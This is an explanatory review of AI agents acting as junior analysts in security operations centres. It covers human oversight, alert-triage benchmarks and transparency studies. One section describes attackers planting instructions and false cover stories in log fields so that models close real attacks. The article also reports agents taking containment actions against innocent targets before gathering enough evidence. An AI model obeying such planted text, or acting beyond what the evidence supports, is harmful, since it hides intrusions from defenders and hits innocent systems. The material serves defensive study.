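# AI as Junior Analyst in Security Operations: Evidence Gathering, Human Control and Accountability to Commanders

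## The junior agent, the senior analyst and the commander

A junior analyst agent is an AI system that collects, filters and interprets evidence about possible cyberattacks and drafts findings for a senior analyst, who is human, to judge. The senior analyst directs the agent, decides what to conclude and presents the conclusion to a commander, the person who acts on it. In the armed forces this is a military commander, and in a company or university it is the head of security or the person running the response to an incident. The senior analyst remains accountable for the judgement, which means having to explain and justify it to someone who can impose consequences.

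Eric Holder, a research psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, and Ning Wang, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, proposed this arrangement in 2021 for military teams that plan network defence. Since then, developers have built agents on large language models, and researchers have begun to score them on benchmarks and watch analysts use them on live alerts. A design proposal can show that a division of labour makes sense in principle, and a benchmark can show how often an agent gets a fixed set of cases right, but only observation can show what a busy analyst does with the agent's answer.

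### How human analysts divide the work

In civilian organisations the work happens in a security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors an organisation's networks and investigates signs of attack. Detection software raises an alert when activity matches a rule. In alert triage, an analyst then closes the alert as harmless or escalates it for deeper investigation. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual division of work, in which tier 1 analysts do the first triage, tier 2 analysts investigate incidents and escalate them, and tier 3 analysts do forensics and hunt for intruders. The paper cites measurements from one large operation in which about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a real attack.

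*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually close account of tier 1 work, because two of the researchers joined a university's SOC as tier 1 analysts during a study of about fourteen months. The centre had between 10 and 20 student analysts at any time, two full-time analysts and two managers. To process a typical alert, an analyst checks whether an outside address has a bad reputation, searches the logs for the internal address that contacted it, looks up which device held that internal address at the time, and then finds the device's owner. Each lookup depends on the one before and uses a different system, so analysts spend much of a shift copying values between browser tabs. Deciding whether the alert is an intrusion or a harmless event that tripped a rule takes a small fraction of the time. Of all the parts of an analyst's job, the lookups look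 the most ready for automation.

The ladder is a convention, and not every centre has one. SANS Institute's *Strategy 3*, a podcast episode on how to structure a SOC, treats tiered and tierless models as a choice for each organisation. MITRE's *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022), a guide from the US not-for-profit research organisation, says that there are thousands of SOCs and that no two are organised in exactly the same way. It advises all of them to define their escalation paths before an incident and write them into standing procedures. According to MITRE, SOCs are most often placed under the chief information officer or the chief information security officer, so one of those two is often the "commander" at the end of the civilian chain.

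The military chain is longer. A US combatant command, the headquarters responsible for operations in a region or a field such as transport, depends on networks that several services and contractors may own. It calls on a cyber protection team to defend them. Before the team accesses the networks, its planner has to agree with the command's staff and the network owners on which systems are essential to the mission. The planner also has to learn how data flows through those systems and what security they already have, arrange access, and brief the colleagues who will do the work.

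Holder and Wang found that planners' circumstances varied a great deal. Some received a precise task about a single component, while others received little more than an instruction to do something about cyber. Some had a current network map, some had an old one, and some had none. Some had a year or two to plan, while others got an urgent call. The command often tasked the team directly, skipping the intermediate headquarters that would normally turn a strategic aim into a workable plan, so the planner had to do much of that work.

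Finally, the planner briefs their superiors and takes questions. *From Evidence to Decisions*, a study based on 15 interviews, found that doctrine and industry standards cover the technical handling of incidents but offer little guidance on how teams produce and adapt briefs for decision-makers.

### Where the idea came from

Holder and Wang's project concerned information sharing and visualisation for combatant commands, and they were looking for a place in the planning process where explainable AI would be useful. They read doctrine, observed teams and interviewed more than 20 team members and other stakeholders. They repeatedly heard complaints that the military had petabytes of possibly valuable data but nobody had the time or the staff to analyse it. Incident reports were a clear example. Large databases held these reports, some fully investigated and some not, but a planner can make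 little use of a report until somebody relates it to the components of a particular network, their weaknesses and the attackers likely to exploit them.

Two conversations shaped the idea. In one, an expert suggested working from ATT&CK, MITRE's public catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques and of the groups known to use them. An analyst can compare a group's usual behaviour in the catalogue with current incident reports to guess which group is attacking, what it will try next, and on which vulnerable machine. The other conversation was with an instructor at the Army's Intelligence Center of Excellence at Fort Huachuca, who explained how junior and senior analysts work together. The junior does the initial research and hands over usable results. The senior has to brief those results up the chain of command and defend them, so must be able to examine them in detail and send the junior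 back with further questions. Holder and Wang gave the junior's role to an AI system.

One instructor's account is weak evidence for a general claim about how analysts work. But the interviews as a whole support the most important part of it, that analysts had to explain their findings in terms of sources, assumptions, logic and limits. An analyst who can't explain a machine's output this way can't use it in a briefing, even if it is accurate.

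### Who does what

The proposed split, task by task, runs as follows.

| Task | Junior analyst agent | Senior analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Define the scope | Matches the target network with similar systems | Names the systems the mission depends on, corrects the map, decides what counts as similar |
| Search | Pulls incident reports, known vulnerabilities and threat models | Adds intelligence the databases lack; filters or weights the records |
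| Match | Relates incidents to vulnerabilities and to groups' usual techniques | Explores how patches and other changes alter the picture |
| Project | Predicts the attacker's likely next steps and where they would happen | Compares possible attacks and looks for ways to confirm or rule out a suspect |
| Judge | Suggests who is present and what to harden or monitor | Ranks the enemy's options by likelihood and risk; decides what the team does |
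| Brief | Supplies a summary with its reasons | Presents the plan to the command, the mission team and the network owners |
| Answer questions | Runs further analysis on request | Takes the questions and justifies the answers |

The word "legwork" understates the agent's role in the left-hand column. The agent drafts both a verdict (what happened) and a recommendation (what to do about it), and both appear on the first screen the senior analyst sees. Holder and Wang based their requirements on a three-level model of situation awareness: perceiving the data, reasoning about the present state, and projecting what comes next. They specified all three levels for the agent. For the human, they could not specify the third in any detail, because the agent's predictions already reach the human as raw input. This seems to be the design's weakest point, because the senior analyst is supposed to own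 the forecast, and the proposal gives the least guidance on how a person can form one independently after reading the agent's.

Roch, Sievers and colleagues (2024) interviewed 27 security experts, most of them senior managers, who similarly divided tasks among AI, humans and the two together, but according to the skills they saw in each rather than by rank. "Junior" describes an agent's authority better than its ability, since an agent that can compare thousands of incident reports in minutes is better at searching than any senior analyst.

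Three operations keep the human in charge of the work. Drill-down means moving from a summary finding to the reasoning and records beneath it. For example, a planner who sees a large circle over a mail server can click on it to read which incidents it represents and which vulnerability the attackers used. Reweighting means changing how much a piece of evidence or an assumption counts and seeing how the conclusion changes. If a network owner mentions that engineers closed a vulnerability last month, the planner can give that vulnerability less weight, and the attack route at the top of the agent's list might drop to third. Retasking means giving the agent a new or corrected question after seeing its first results. If the agent cannot tell two suspected groups apart, the planner might ask which techniques only one of them uses and where those techniques would leave traces on this network.

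### Mock-up screens and ten experts

There was no working agent in 2021, so Holder and Wang drew screens in Microsoft Visio, a diagramming program, and walked ten experts through them in three sessions. The drawings were meant to get the experts talking about how they would use such a system.

The experts liked the concept, and most consistently asked to be able to edit the agent's information. They expected the network maps to be out of date and wanted to correct them and compare conflicting maps side by side. They wanted to add new vulnerabilities and attack methods learned from intelligence sources or from colleagues on the offensive side. To clear false alarms, they wanted to mark patterns as harmless, such as an "incident" that recurs every time a certain system starts up. They also wanted planners to be able to export the analysis and take its open questions to the network owner. They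 warned that what makes two systems "similar" depends on the mission, which matters because the agent's whole method relies on evidence from similar systems.

The sessions provide good evidence about what planners know that isn't in databases, but weak evidence about how planners would behave, since nobody had to catch a wrong answer or work against a deadline.

*Simulated Cyber Analyst for Network Vulnerability Assessment* (Wang, Karpurapu and Holder, 2022) generated artificial incident reports from ATT&CK to avoid using sensitive military records. It represented each attack as a list of 191 ones and zeros, one for each technique, and flipped 38 entries at random to imitate attackers who depart from their habits. It then tested how well five standard machine-learning methods identified the group behind each attack. Naive Bayes got 98.5% right, a support vector machine 97.1%, nearest neighbours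 93.2%, a decision tree 88.1% and random forests 48.3%. (The paper's text ranks nearest neighbours and the decision tree highest, but its own figures contradict this.) These scores mostly measure how well a method recovers a known signature through added noise, and real attackers may not match their ATT&CK entries.

For the attacker's next move, the program looked at sequences of three techniques. Each sequence got a score for each group:

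score = (times the sequence appears in the group's attacks) ÷ (number of attacks by the group)

Given the last two techniques seen on a machine, the program picked the highest-scoring sequence that began with them and predicted its third member.

Wang and colleagues' choice of what to show the human is more relevant to the division of labour. The decision tree's only explanation for its answer was a path of techniques, eleven in the printed example, which they judged too hard for a novice to follow. They used nearest neighbours instead, so that the screen could list the best-fitting groups and show the distance to each as a confidence score. In effect, they accepted about five points less accuracy than the best method offered in return for an explanation a person could weigh.

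They also built a testbed in which a participant plays the senior analyst. The participant inspects three simulated networks of 10 or 11 nodes and decides which weaknesses to repair, without enough hours to repair them all. The simulation then shows which machines are compromised. They planned experiments with human participants among their immediate next steps, but the results seem never to have been published, though an unpublished or restricted report may exist. The original proposal therefore still lacks a published test of its central claim, that explanations from a junior agent help a senior analyst make better decisions.

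### How far the comparison with a human junior goes

The comparison describes the workflow well. Someone has to assemble the context before anyone can judge it, this takes most of the time, and whoever judges it needs to see how it was assembled. The comparison also fits responsibility. Banstola and colleagues, whose language-model agent gathers evidence and drafts reports, start from the premise that a human must close the ticket and answer for the decision, even if the AI supplied wrong information.

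The analogy with a human junior fails first on discipline. A human junior who is caught skipping a log has a reputation to repair and will probably check that log next time. A reprimand doesn't affect software this way. The organisation can switch the agent off or replace it, but that doesn't make the agent's next draft more careful. The senior analyst therefore loses a safeguard that is easy to overlook in human teams, where the junior also stands to suffer from a bad finding.

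Correcting an agent also differs from correcting a person. A person who hears on Monday that the backup server sets off the same alert every night should remember it on Tuesday, but whether an agent does depends on its design. In the university SOC, analysts changed the agent's behaviour mainly by editing its system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before it starts a task, and they kept several named versions for different investigations. A lesson lasts if somebody writes it into the prompt. It then remains when a student analyst leaves after a year or two, which is why MITRE urges SOCs to record what their staff know. But someone has to be responsible for maintaining the instructions.

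A human junior who is out of their depth tends to show it, in a hesitant answer or a patchy draft, and a good senior notices. A language model can write a wrong finding in the same assured prose as a right one. Banstola and colleagues cite an experiment with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents in which fully automatic summaries often left out critical details or introduced factual errors. Holder and Wang wanted the agent to display its uncertainty, including weak matches, gaps in the data and the chance that an attacker was hiding, but displaying confidence helps only if that confidence is well founded. The danger is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Crowley (2026), in *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*, reports that 79% of respondents use AI or machine-learning tools while only 36% have built them into a defined workflow, and warns of "confident,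 well-formatted output that no one has the expertise to challenge". That warning is Crowley's reading of the figures, and the survey did not measure how often such output misleads anyone.

The comparison between an agent and a junior analyst fails here, because human juniors develop that expertise on the job and become the next seniors. The students in the university SOC learned to judge alerts by working through them, and MITRE advises every centre to develop its own talent because the market can't supply enough. An agent that takes over the searching and matching may also take away the practice through which people learn to tell when a search has gone wrong.

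## How the agent gathers evidence and what it filters out

### From the network map to a draft finding

Under the 2021 military proposal, the senior analyst might name a mail server at a supply base as a system the mission depends on. The agent would take the server's description from the network map and then look for similar mail servers, because a single server may have only a few incident reports, while a hundred similar ones may have enough to show a pattern.

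Next, the agent compares the incident reports for these servers with the vulnerability databases and the ATT&CK records. It ranks a vulnerability highest if the mail server has it, attackers have already exploited it, and the groups that seem to be active on this network tend to use it. The draft finding then summarises the results.

Each of these matches also excludes some records. If the map lists an old version of the mail software, the agent will retrieve vulnerabilities for that version instead of the one in use. If it treats only servers with the same operating system as similar, it will miss a report of the same attack on a server with a different one. The summary screen would look normal in both cases. The proposal required the agent to explain why it had selected or rejected records, but in 2021 this was only a written requirement.

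### The query loop

A language-model agent has more freedom than this. It reads an alert, queries a database, reads the results, decides what to look up next, and stops when it judges it has enough evidence. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov, 2026) describes a small agent of this kind, from the University of Oslo and the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, that is simple enough to follow step by step.

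1. An alert arrives that says only "Suspicious behaviour". A standard query counts the events in the surrounding half-hour and lists the most frequent warnings and network addresses.
2. A language model reads this overview and plans a search. It can choose up to four ready-made queries and write one of its own, and it must also pick keywords to look for in the plain-text logs.
3. Ordinary software runs the plan, with safeguards that stop the model from altering any data.
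4. A second call to the model summarises the results.
5. A third call reads the summary and returns a verdict of malicious, benign or uncertain, or asks for another round. The researchers allowed one extra round.

Each of four models ran this loop 100 times on logs from an attack and 100 times on logs from a quiet period. When the models got only the overview and ran no searches, none ever called the attack malicious. With searches, GPT-5-mini called it malicious in all 100 runs, Qwen3 in 95, Claude 3 Haiku in 94 and Gemma 3 in 81, and no model called it benign more than four times. On the quiet logs, only 2 of the 400 runs ended in a malicious verdict. But GPT-5-mini answered "uncertain" every time, so it would have passed all 100 of these harmless cases to a human.

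The searches clearly supplied information needed for the verdict. However, the 800 runs covered only two cases. The researchers invented the alert, and the attack was easy to notice, with 286 failed logins to a single account. We can therefore conclude from the scores that the loop is fairly consistent on an easy attack, but we learn very little about how it handles subtle ones.

The loop can also lose evidence. Each query returns at most five rows, and several of the ready-made queries rank their results by frequency, so an intruder who triggers one warning can rank below five noisy but harmless machines and be left out. The call that gives the verdict receives only the summary, not the log records, so anything the summary omits can't affect the verdict.

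### Why the dismissed alerts matter most

A senior analyst can question anything the agent shows them and ask for the records behind it, but nothing normally prompts them to question an alert the agent closed. When the agent escalates a harmless alert, a human loses some time and discovers the mistake, whereas nobody discovers that it closed a real one until the attack does visible damage. Until then, a month in which the agent closed alerts about real attacks looks to the senior analyst much like a quiet month.

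Ndichu and colleagues write the filter's task as an optimisation problem:

minimise P(suppress | malicious), subject to P(suppress) ≥ target

The filter should suppress as few real attacks as possible while removing at least a set share of all alerts. If a manager sets that share at 90%, the filter has to remove at least 90% of alerts, whether or not that many can be removed safely. Because real attacks are so rare, a filter can miss all of them and still be right about nearly every alert it closes.

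Some of the filtering happens before the agent starts. When a detection rule raises too many false alarms, analysts usually add an exclusion, such as an instruction to ignore the backup program. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) traced nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a large public collection of detection rules. Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. The paper estimates that 86.7% of exclusions were still in force after three years, and that they lasted just as long when their rule was the only one covering an attack technique. Many were also easy to exploit, since a program without special privileges could satisfy 64.1% of the exclusions that relied on file paths.

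An agent that starts from alerts will never see the activity that these exclusions hide. The experts who reviewed the 2021 mock-ups wanted to add similar exclusions. Their request is reasonable, and each exclusion in SigmaHQ was probably reasonable when someone added it, but nobody is responsible for removing them. Individual SOCs may maintain their own rules better or worse than a public collection does.

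### ALERT-BENCH

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on false dismissals. The team built ALERT-BENCH, a benchmark that replays recorded network activity through a working SIEM (security information and event management system), the searchable store of logs and alerts that most SOCs rely on. The agent starts with one alert and no other evidence. It can search for related alerts, follow an address or user name through the records, count alerts over time, look for unusual patterns, and look up which machine is which. It must then dismiss or escalate the alert and give a reason.

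The main test used 1,247 alerts from a simulated organisation over four days. Of these alerts, 225 came from an attack and 1,022 from harmless activity. The researchers gave every alert to five agents that used the same model, GPT-4.1, and the same search tools but organised the investigation differently.

| Approach | How it works | Attack alerts missed, of 225 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes up to three searches, then answers | 91 |
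| Self-Refine | Investigates, then criticises and revises its own answer | 115 |
| ReAct | Searches step by step, with each result guiding the next search | 116 |
| Self-Consistency | Runs three separate ReAct investigations and takes the majority answer | 122 |
| Chain-of-Verification | Investigates, then writes and answers checking questions before revising | 158 |

The simplest method, Direct-Prompt, did best but still missed 40.4% of the attack alerts. The worst method missed 70.2%. Chain-of-Verification used more than six times as much text per alert as Direct-Prompt and missed 67 more attacks. (The counts for Self-Refine and ReAct follow from the published totals and scores.)

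Of the 225 missed attacks, all five agents missed only 26. At least one agent escalated each of the other 199, so the tools usually gave access to enough evidence for a correct decision. Whether an agent made that decision depended heavily on how it searched.

GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and newer models may well score higher. The kinds of failure seen in these agents will probably stay relevant longer than the percentages, and Tsegai and colleagues could study them closely because they kept transcripts of all 6,235 investigations.

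#### Empty searches

ReAct dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned records, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. Four of the five approaches dismissed at least 88% of attacks after finding nothing. Harder alerts may produce more empty searches, which could explain part of this pattern, so the comparison doesn't prove that empty results caused the dismissals.

But the benchmark's totals suggest that the agents took these results as evidence that alerts were harmless. Across the five approaches, investigations that found no records led to 1,148 dismissals, and 211 of them were attacks. That is 18.4%, while attacks made up 18.0% of the whole sample. Finding nothing had not made an alert any more likely to be harmless, yet the agents closed nearly all of these cases. An empty search for a user name in the last ten minutes shows only that the name didn't appear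 in those records during that time. The agent may have searched too short a period or misspelt the name, or the attack may have left its traces under an address instead.

#### Self-review

Two of the approaches reviewed their answers before submitting them, and both reviews introduced more errors than they fixed. Self-Refine corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 correct ones to wrong, while Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 and got 132 newly wrong. Self-Refine's review raised its false alarms from 8 to 65. Chain-of-Verification's review rejected real findings, reducing the number of attacks it caught from 121 to 67.

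In 74 of the 95 cases where the agent changed its conclusion under Self-Refine, it had no new records. It had only reread the same evidence, with its earlier reasoning still in view. Telling an agent to double-check its work may therefore not make it safer.

#### Effort before closing

A careful organisation would demand more evidence for closing an alert than for escalating it, since a human will review escalated alerts but nobody will check the closed ones. None of the five approaches worked this way. The average number of searches before a dismissal was within about 25% of the number before an escalation, and four of the five approaches found fewer records before dismissing. ReAct, for example, averaged 0.92 successful searches before a dismissal and 1.24 before an escalation.

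### AIDA: making dismissal harder

Tsegai and colleagues then designed an agent, AIDA (Adversarial Investigation and Dialectical Analysis), to address these failures. It splits the work among four components, which share a ledger that they can add to but never overwrite.

The *Strategist* decides what to look for. It sends each request to the *Executor*, ordinary software that runs the search and records the result in the ledger under one of three labels: records found, search ran but found nothing, or search failed. After at most five searches, the Strategist must propose a verdict and cite the entries that support it. The *Adversary* then checks the proposal against the ledger without seeing the Strategist's reasoning. It can object that the evidence contradicts the proposal or that something important is missing. The *Judge* weighs the proposal and the objection. It needs concrete evidence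 of malicious activity to escalate the alert, and either a positive reason to think the activity is harmless or a sufficiently complete investigation to dismiss it. If neither standard is met, the Judge can order another round, up to three in total.

In one investigation, a user had logged in to a mail server seven times in three minutes from the same internal address. The Strategist flagged this as a likely automated attack and proposed to escalate, with a confidence of 0.95. The Adversary pointed out that the ledger contained no failed logins and no outside address, and that a mail program reconnecting would produce the same pattern. The Judge correctly dismissed the alert.

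On the same 1,247 alerts, AIDA missed 3.1% of the attacks (7). It escalated 230 alerts (18.4%), of which only 12 were harmless. It searched about twice as much before dismissing an alert as before escalating one. It cost about 11 cents per alert. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran cite a measured SOC that received at least 24,000 alerts a day, a volume at which AIDA would cost roughly $2,600 a day.

This is a large improvement, but its cause is less clear. The Judge overruled the Strategist 31 times, each time to clear a harmless alert, as in the mail example, so it never caught an attack that the Strategist had wanted to dismiss. With GPT-4.1, it also never ordered a second round. In a smaller test on 300 alerts, the Strategist working alone caught 50 of 54 attacks, as many as the full system, and the other roles only reduced false alarms from five to one. The Adversary's own contribution was too small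 to distinguish from chance.

So the gain in attacks caught seems to come from the Strategist, its instructions and the labelled ledger, rather than from the debate that follows. The researchers instructed the Strategist that dismissal is the riskier decision and that, in scanning cases, the alert itself may be the only evidence. The second instruction suits this benchmark very well, because 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from an intruder scanning a web server for hidden directories or weak WordPress software, and the researchers had adjusted the instructions using other alerts from the same four days. AIDA missed four of the other five attack alerts. Five is far too few to estimate a miss rate, but these alerts included the only ones from an intruder gaining higher privileges, which is the kind of event a SOC most wants to hear about.

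In a second scenario with more varied attacks, including password cracking and data theft, AIDA missed one of about 20 attack alerts among 337. The Strategist searched for a web address that occurred only once, so it found only the original alert, and the Adversary and Judge agreed with its conclusion. A reviewer who reads only the ledger can't base an objection on a record that nobody retrieved. Both scenarios come from the same family of simulated data. AIDA's quality also depends on the model that runs it. The open-weight Qwen3.5 9B matched GPT-4.1 on the smaller test, while Llama 3.1 8B caught about one attack in ten.

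### Other ways to limit what an agent can close

*CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) divides evidence-gathering among seven specialised workflows, such as those for suspicious logins or newly created accounts. One agent identifies the type of alert and sends it to one or more of these workflows. Each has its own searches and thresholds, and the system escalates an alert if any workflow does. On investigations from real companies, the false-positive rate was 14.2%, compared with 24.9% for a single agent with tools, but the median alert took two and a half minutes instead of 45 seconds.

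The published results don't include a rate of missed attacks, so we can't tell whether the escalate-if-any rule is as cautious as it sounds. The score for alerts that needed action, which combines misses and false alarms, rose from 0.66 to 0.78 out of 1. CORTEX labels alerts with insufficient evidence "Undetermined" but classes them as "non-actionable", which looks risky. The Norwegian system returns "uncertain" as a separate verdict, so a human can at least see that the question is still open.

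A different approach is to restrict the model's authority with a fixed policy. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tested this in a simulation modelled on Google's published infrastructure. Two versions of Google's Gemini read every alert and removed about 90% of the false alarms. But of the 39 attacks that the earlier stages had detected, one version closed every alert for 12 and the other for 17, which removed those attacks from the analysts' queue.

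In the redesigned version, alerts above a set risk score go straight to analysts and the model never sees them. The model can close the rest only if it gives a confidence of at least 0.9. The earlier stages, which Canale had also improved, found 127 attacks, and 102 of them went straight to analysts. Gemini 4 closed none of the other 25, but it closed four attacks when Canale generated three new simulated periods. The results come from one researcher's simulation, but other teams can easily apply the principle of deciding which alerts a model may not close before giving it the power to close any. The policy can't help with attacks that the earlier stages miss, and on types of attack that Canale had kept out of the tuning, the whole pipeline found only 14 of 81.

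Some systems also filter the explanation. In *Information-Dense Reasoning for Efficient and Auditable Security Alert Triage*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) shorten chains of 10 to 15 reasoning steps to between three and five, keeping the steps that most affect the answer relative to their length, and train models on the shortened chains. A busy analyst will probably prefer the shorter explanation, but it could easily omit a step such as "searched the login records and found nothing", which may be the one the analyst most needs to read.

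### Evidence that the attacker wrote

The gaps in evidence described so far are accidental, but an attacker can also plant misleading evidence. This is possible because outsiders or intruders can influence much of the text the agent reads, such as file names, the wording of commands and the reasons people give for needing access.

In Canale's simulation, attackers rarely succeeded by writing instructions to the agent in these fields. Fixed phrases of this sort caused the smaller Gemini model to close one additional case, and Gemini 4 none. Plausible cover stories, which made malicious activity look like routine maintenance, worked better. Within eight attempts, an automated attacker that could see the verdict and try again got the smaller model to close 56% of the cases that model had not already closed by itself, and Gemini 4 to close 17% of such cases. Real attackers seldom see the verdict,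 so these rates are probably on the high side.

Telling the model to treat every field as data doesn't protect it from a false cover story, which is also data. A human junior could fall for it too. As a good senior would suggest, the agent should check the story against a source that the attacker can't write to. If a command is described as part of an approved repair, the agent should look for the approval in the change records and treat the description as unverified until it finds one. This requires provenance that covers who could have written a piece of text as well as where the agent found it. Evidence from several systems also helps. In the full version of Canale's pipeline, the automated attacker failed to hide any of the seven attacks it targeted, because each had raised another alert that the attacker's text couldn't reach.

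Deceptive evidence can also push an agent towards doing too much. *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) tested four models on incident response in which some of the evidence was adversarial. GPT-5.2 acted to contain a threat in all 40 of its episodes, usually before it had gathered enough evidence, and had a false-positive rate of 82.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate was 45%. Whenever the models acted, they had identified the real threat, but they also hit innocent targets. Language-model agents therefore shouldn't be assumed to underreact or overreact by nature, since much depends on the task and on what the designers have told the agent about the consequences of each error.

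### What a filter should disclose

A senior analyst can't review everything the agent dismissed, because then the agent would save no work. But the agent can report how it filtered. For a closed alert, it might usefully report that it ran six searches: three returned records, two found nothing, and one failed because the login database was unavailable. For the two empty searches, it would list the names, systems and time periods it searched. The report must distinguish empty searches from failed ones, because a failed search provides no evidence. AIDA's ledger already records this difference, and the Norwegian system counts how many queries it planned, how many ran and how many returned anything. The agent should also report when a row limit cut off the results, and which standing exclusions apply to the rule that raised the alert. Tsegai and colleagues leave for future work the question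 of whether analysts would use such a record.

The senior analyst also needs to see some of the dismissed alerts themselves. A random sample is good for exposing a bad filter but much less useful for checking a good one. Direct-Prompt closed about 1,112 alerts in ALERT-BENCH, including 91 attacks, so a sample of 50 would contain about four attacks on average and almost certainly at least one. AIDA closed 1,017 alerts, including 7 attacks, so a sample of 50 would have only about a 30% chance of including any. In a real SOC, where perhaps one alert in ten thousand is an attack, an analyst could read random dismissals for weeks without finding a missed attack.

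Part of the sample should therefore come from the dismissals most likely to be wrong, such as those where every search found nothing or where a second agent, organised differently, reaches the opposite verdict. A SOC can also run simulated attacks on its own network and count how many of the resulting alerts the agent closes. Because the SOC knows these attacks took place, it can use them to measure the agent's miss rate, which it cannot do by reading dismissed alerts alone.

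## Drill-down: tracing a finding to its evidence

When the agent escalates an alert, the senior analyst receives a draft finding and has to decide how much of it to believe. To check the finding, the analyst needs a trail from each claim back to its evidence.

Analysts already keep such a trail for their own work. For *An analysis of expertise in intelligence analysis*, Hepenstal, Zhang and colleagues interviewed six experienced defence intelligence analysts, four of whom described writing down the judgements and caveats behind a claim and preserving an audit trail to the source reports. Analysts who receive an agent's finding can't fill gaps in the trail from memory, as they could with their own research, so the agent's software has to save the trail while the agent works.

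### What an agent should show

Holder and Wang took their starting point from research on military robots. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, proposed a model of what an operator needs to see in order to understand an agent's intent, performance, plans and reasoning. It has three levels:

1. What the agent is doing: its current state, its goals and the actions it proposes.
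2. Why: its reasoning, and the constraints it took into account.
3. What it expects to happen: the likely consequences, the chance of success and the uncertainty in these predictions.

A supply robot might show that it plans to take the northern road (level 1), that the southern road is blocked (level 2), and that it will probably arrive twenty minutes late (level 3). The levels resemble the steps in Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness, in which perception, comprehension and projection each build on the one before. But Chen and colleagues treat their levels as separate kinds of information, and an operator in a hurry might need only the proposed action and its expected outcome.

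With this model, Chen and colleagues wanted a display that would make people less likely to accept an agent's bad advice or reject its good advice. They therefore expected transparency to lower trust when it revealed that an agent was unreliable. They also expected more work for the operator, who would have more to read, although the agent could offset some of this by doing calculations the operator would otherwise do.

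### From robots to incident reports

A robot's operator mainly needs to understand a plan, but a junior analyst agent also produces an analysis of other people's records. Holder and Wang therefore applied the three levels to the stages of that analysis and listed what the agent would have to explain at each one. They listed uncertainty separately because it can enter at any stage.

| Requirement | What the agent supplies | What it has to explain |
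|---|---|---|
| Data | The incidents, vulnerabilities and threat models that apply to the network | Why it selected or rejected a record, and why it counted another system as similar |
| Reasoning | Where the network is weak, how attackers have hit it, and which groups seem active | Why it ranked one vulnerability above another, and which details separate one suspected group from the next |
| Projection | The attackers' likely next steps and where they would take them | Which threat model it relied on and how it matched that model to this network |
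| Uncertainty | Its confidence in each result and the assumptions behind it | Where the analysis is weakest: missing data, loose matches, unknown patches, or attackers hiding their activity |

The clickable mock-up screens were based on these requirements. The opening screen summarised the scope of the analysis, the findings on threats, incidents and vulnerabilities, and the recommended actions. From there the planner could open the incident map, which had larger circles where there had been more incidents, and click on a circle to see the suspected attacker, the techniques used and the vulnerability exploited. The planner could also filter the map by date, attacker or stage of attack.

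A second map showed incidents on the target network in one colour and those on similar systems in another, and the colours blended where both had the same kind of incident. A planner could use this map to look for attacks that earlier analysts had missed. On a third screen, triangles marked each vulnerability as high, medium or low, and a date slider let the planner compare attacks with the dates of patches. If attacks through one vulnerability stopped after a patch, the planner could set that vulnerability aside. The ratings were supposed to combine how easily an attacker could use a vulnerability with how much damage would follow, so a medium rating could mean an easy attack that does little harm or a difficult one that does a lot. The planner would have to open the triangle to find out which.

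The trail on these screens ends at the incident report, which contains another person's conclusion. If a report names a group, the planner can confirm that the agent copied the name correctly but can't see whether the report's writer had good grounds for it. An agent in a SOC queries the logs directly, so its senior analyst can trace a finding back to them.

### Experiments on the transparency model

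By the time Holder and Wang adopted the model, researchers had tested it in three simulated military tasks. None involved cyber defence.

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado and colleagues, 2016), participants directed a mixed team of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, an agent recommended a first-choice plan and a backup. Every participant completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. In three of every eight, the agent's first choice was wrong because it lacked information, such as the commander's intent or a piece of intelligence.

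The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review of research for the US military, reports that adding the agent's reasons to its basic plan increased correct acceptances by 11% and correct rejections by 12%. Adding predictions and their uncertainty increased correct acceptances by only a further 2%, but correct rejections by 14%. The extra information was therefore useful mainly when the agent was wrong. Participants took no longer to respond and reported no higher workload.

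*Using Agent Transparency To Support Situation Awareness Of The Autonomous Squad Member* (Selkowitz, Lakhmani and Chen, 2017) describes a study of a simulated robot that carried supplies for an infantry squad. Participants watched for threats while keeping track of the robot through four versions of its display. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2018) reports that participants trusted the robot more and understood its reasoning better when the display included its predictions as well as its reasons. The effects were modest, with the display accounting for about 6% of the variation in comprehension and 10% in trust. Adding the robot's uncertainty to the display brought no further benefit. Workload didn't differ between displays, as *Agent Transparency And The Autonomous Squad Member* (Selkowitz, Lakhmani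 and colleagues, 2016) had also reported.

In the experiment most relevant to drill-down, giving people more information made their decisions worse. Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, had 60 participants guide a convoy through a simulated city while watching for threats and answering messages from their command. An agent suggested 18 route changes, 6 of them wrong. One group of 20 saw only the suggestion. Another group also saw a short reason, such as dense fog ahead. A third saw the reason and the age of the information behind it, such as one hour.

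| What participants saw | Wrong suggestions accepted, average out of 6 |
|---|---|
| Suggestion only | 3.25 |
| Suggestion and reason | 1.14 |
| Suggestion, reason and age of the information | 2.65 |

Giving a reason of two or three words cut the errors by about two-thirds, but adding the age of the information undid most of that gain. Wright and colleagues think participants found the age ambiguous. A four-hour-old report of fog might mean the fog has cleared or that it has been there all morning. Someone with several other tasks may let the agent decide. The two groups that made more errors also reported more trust in the agent, so a SOC that chooses a display by asking analysts whether they trust it could choose one that leads to more errors.

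In a second experiment, participants could also see the hazards on the alternative route. The agent's reasons then had little effect on how often they accepted bad suggestions, and differences between individuals mattered more.

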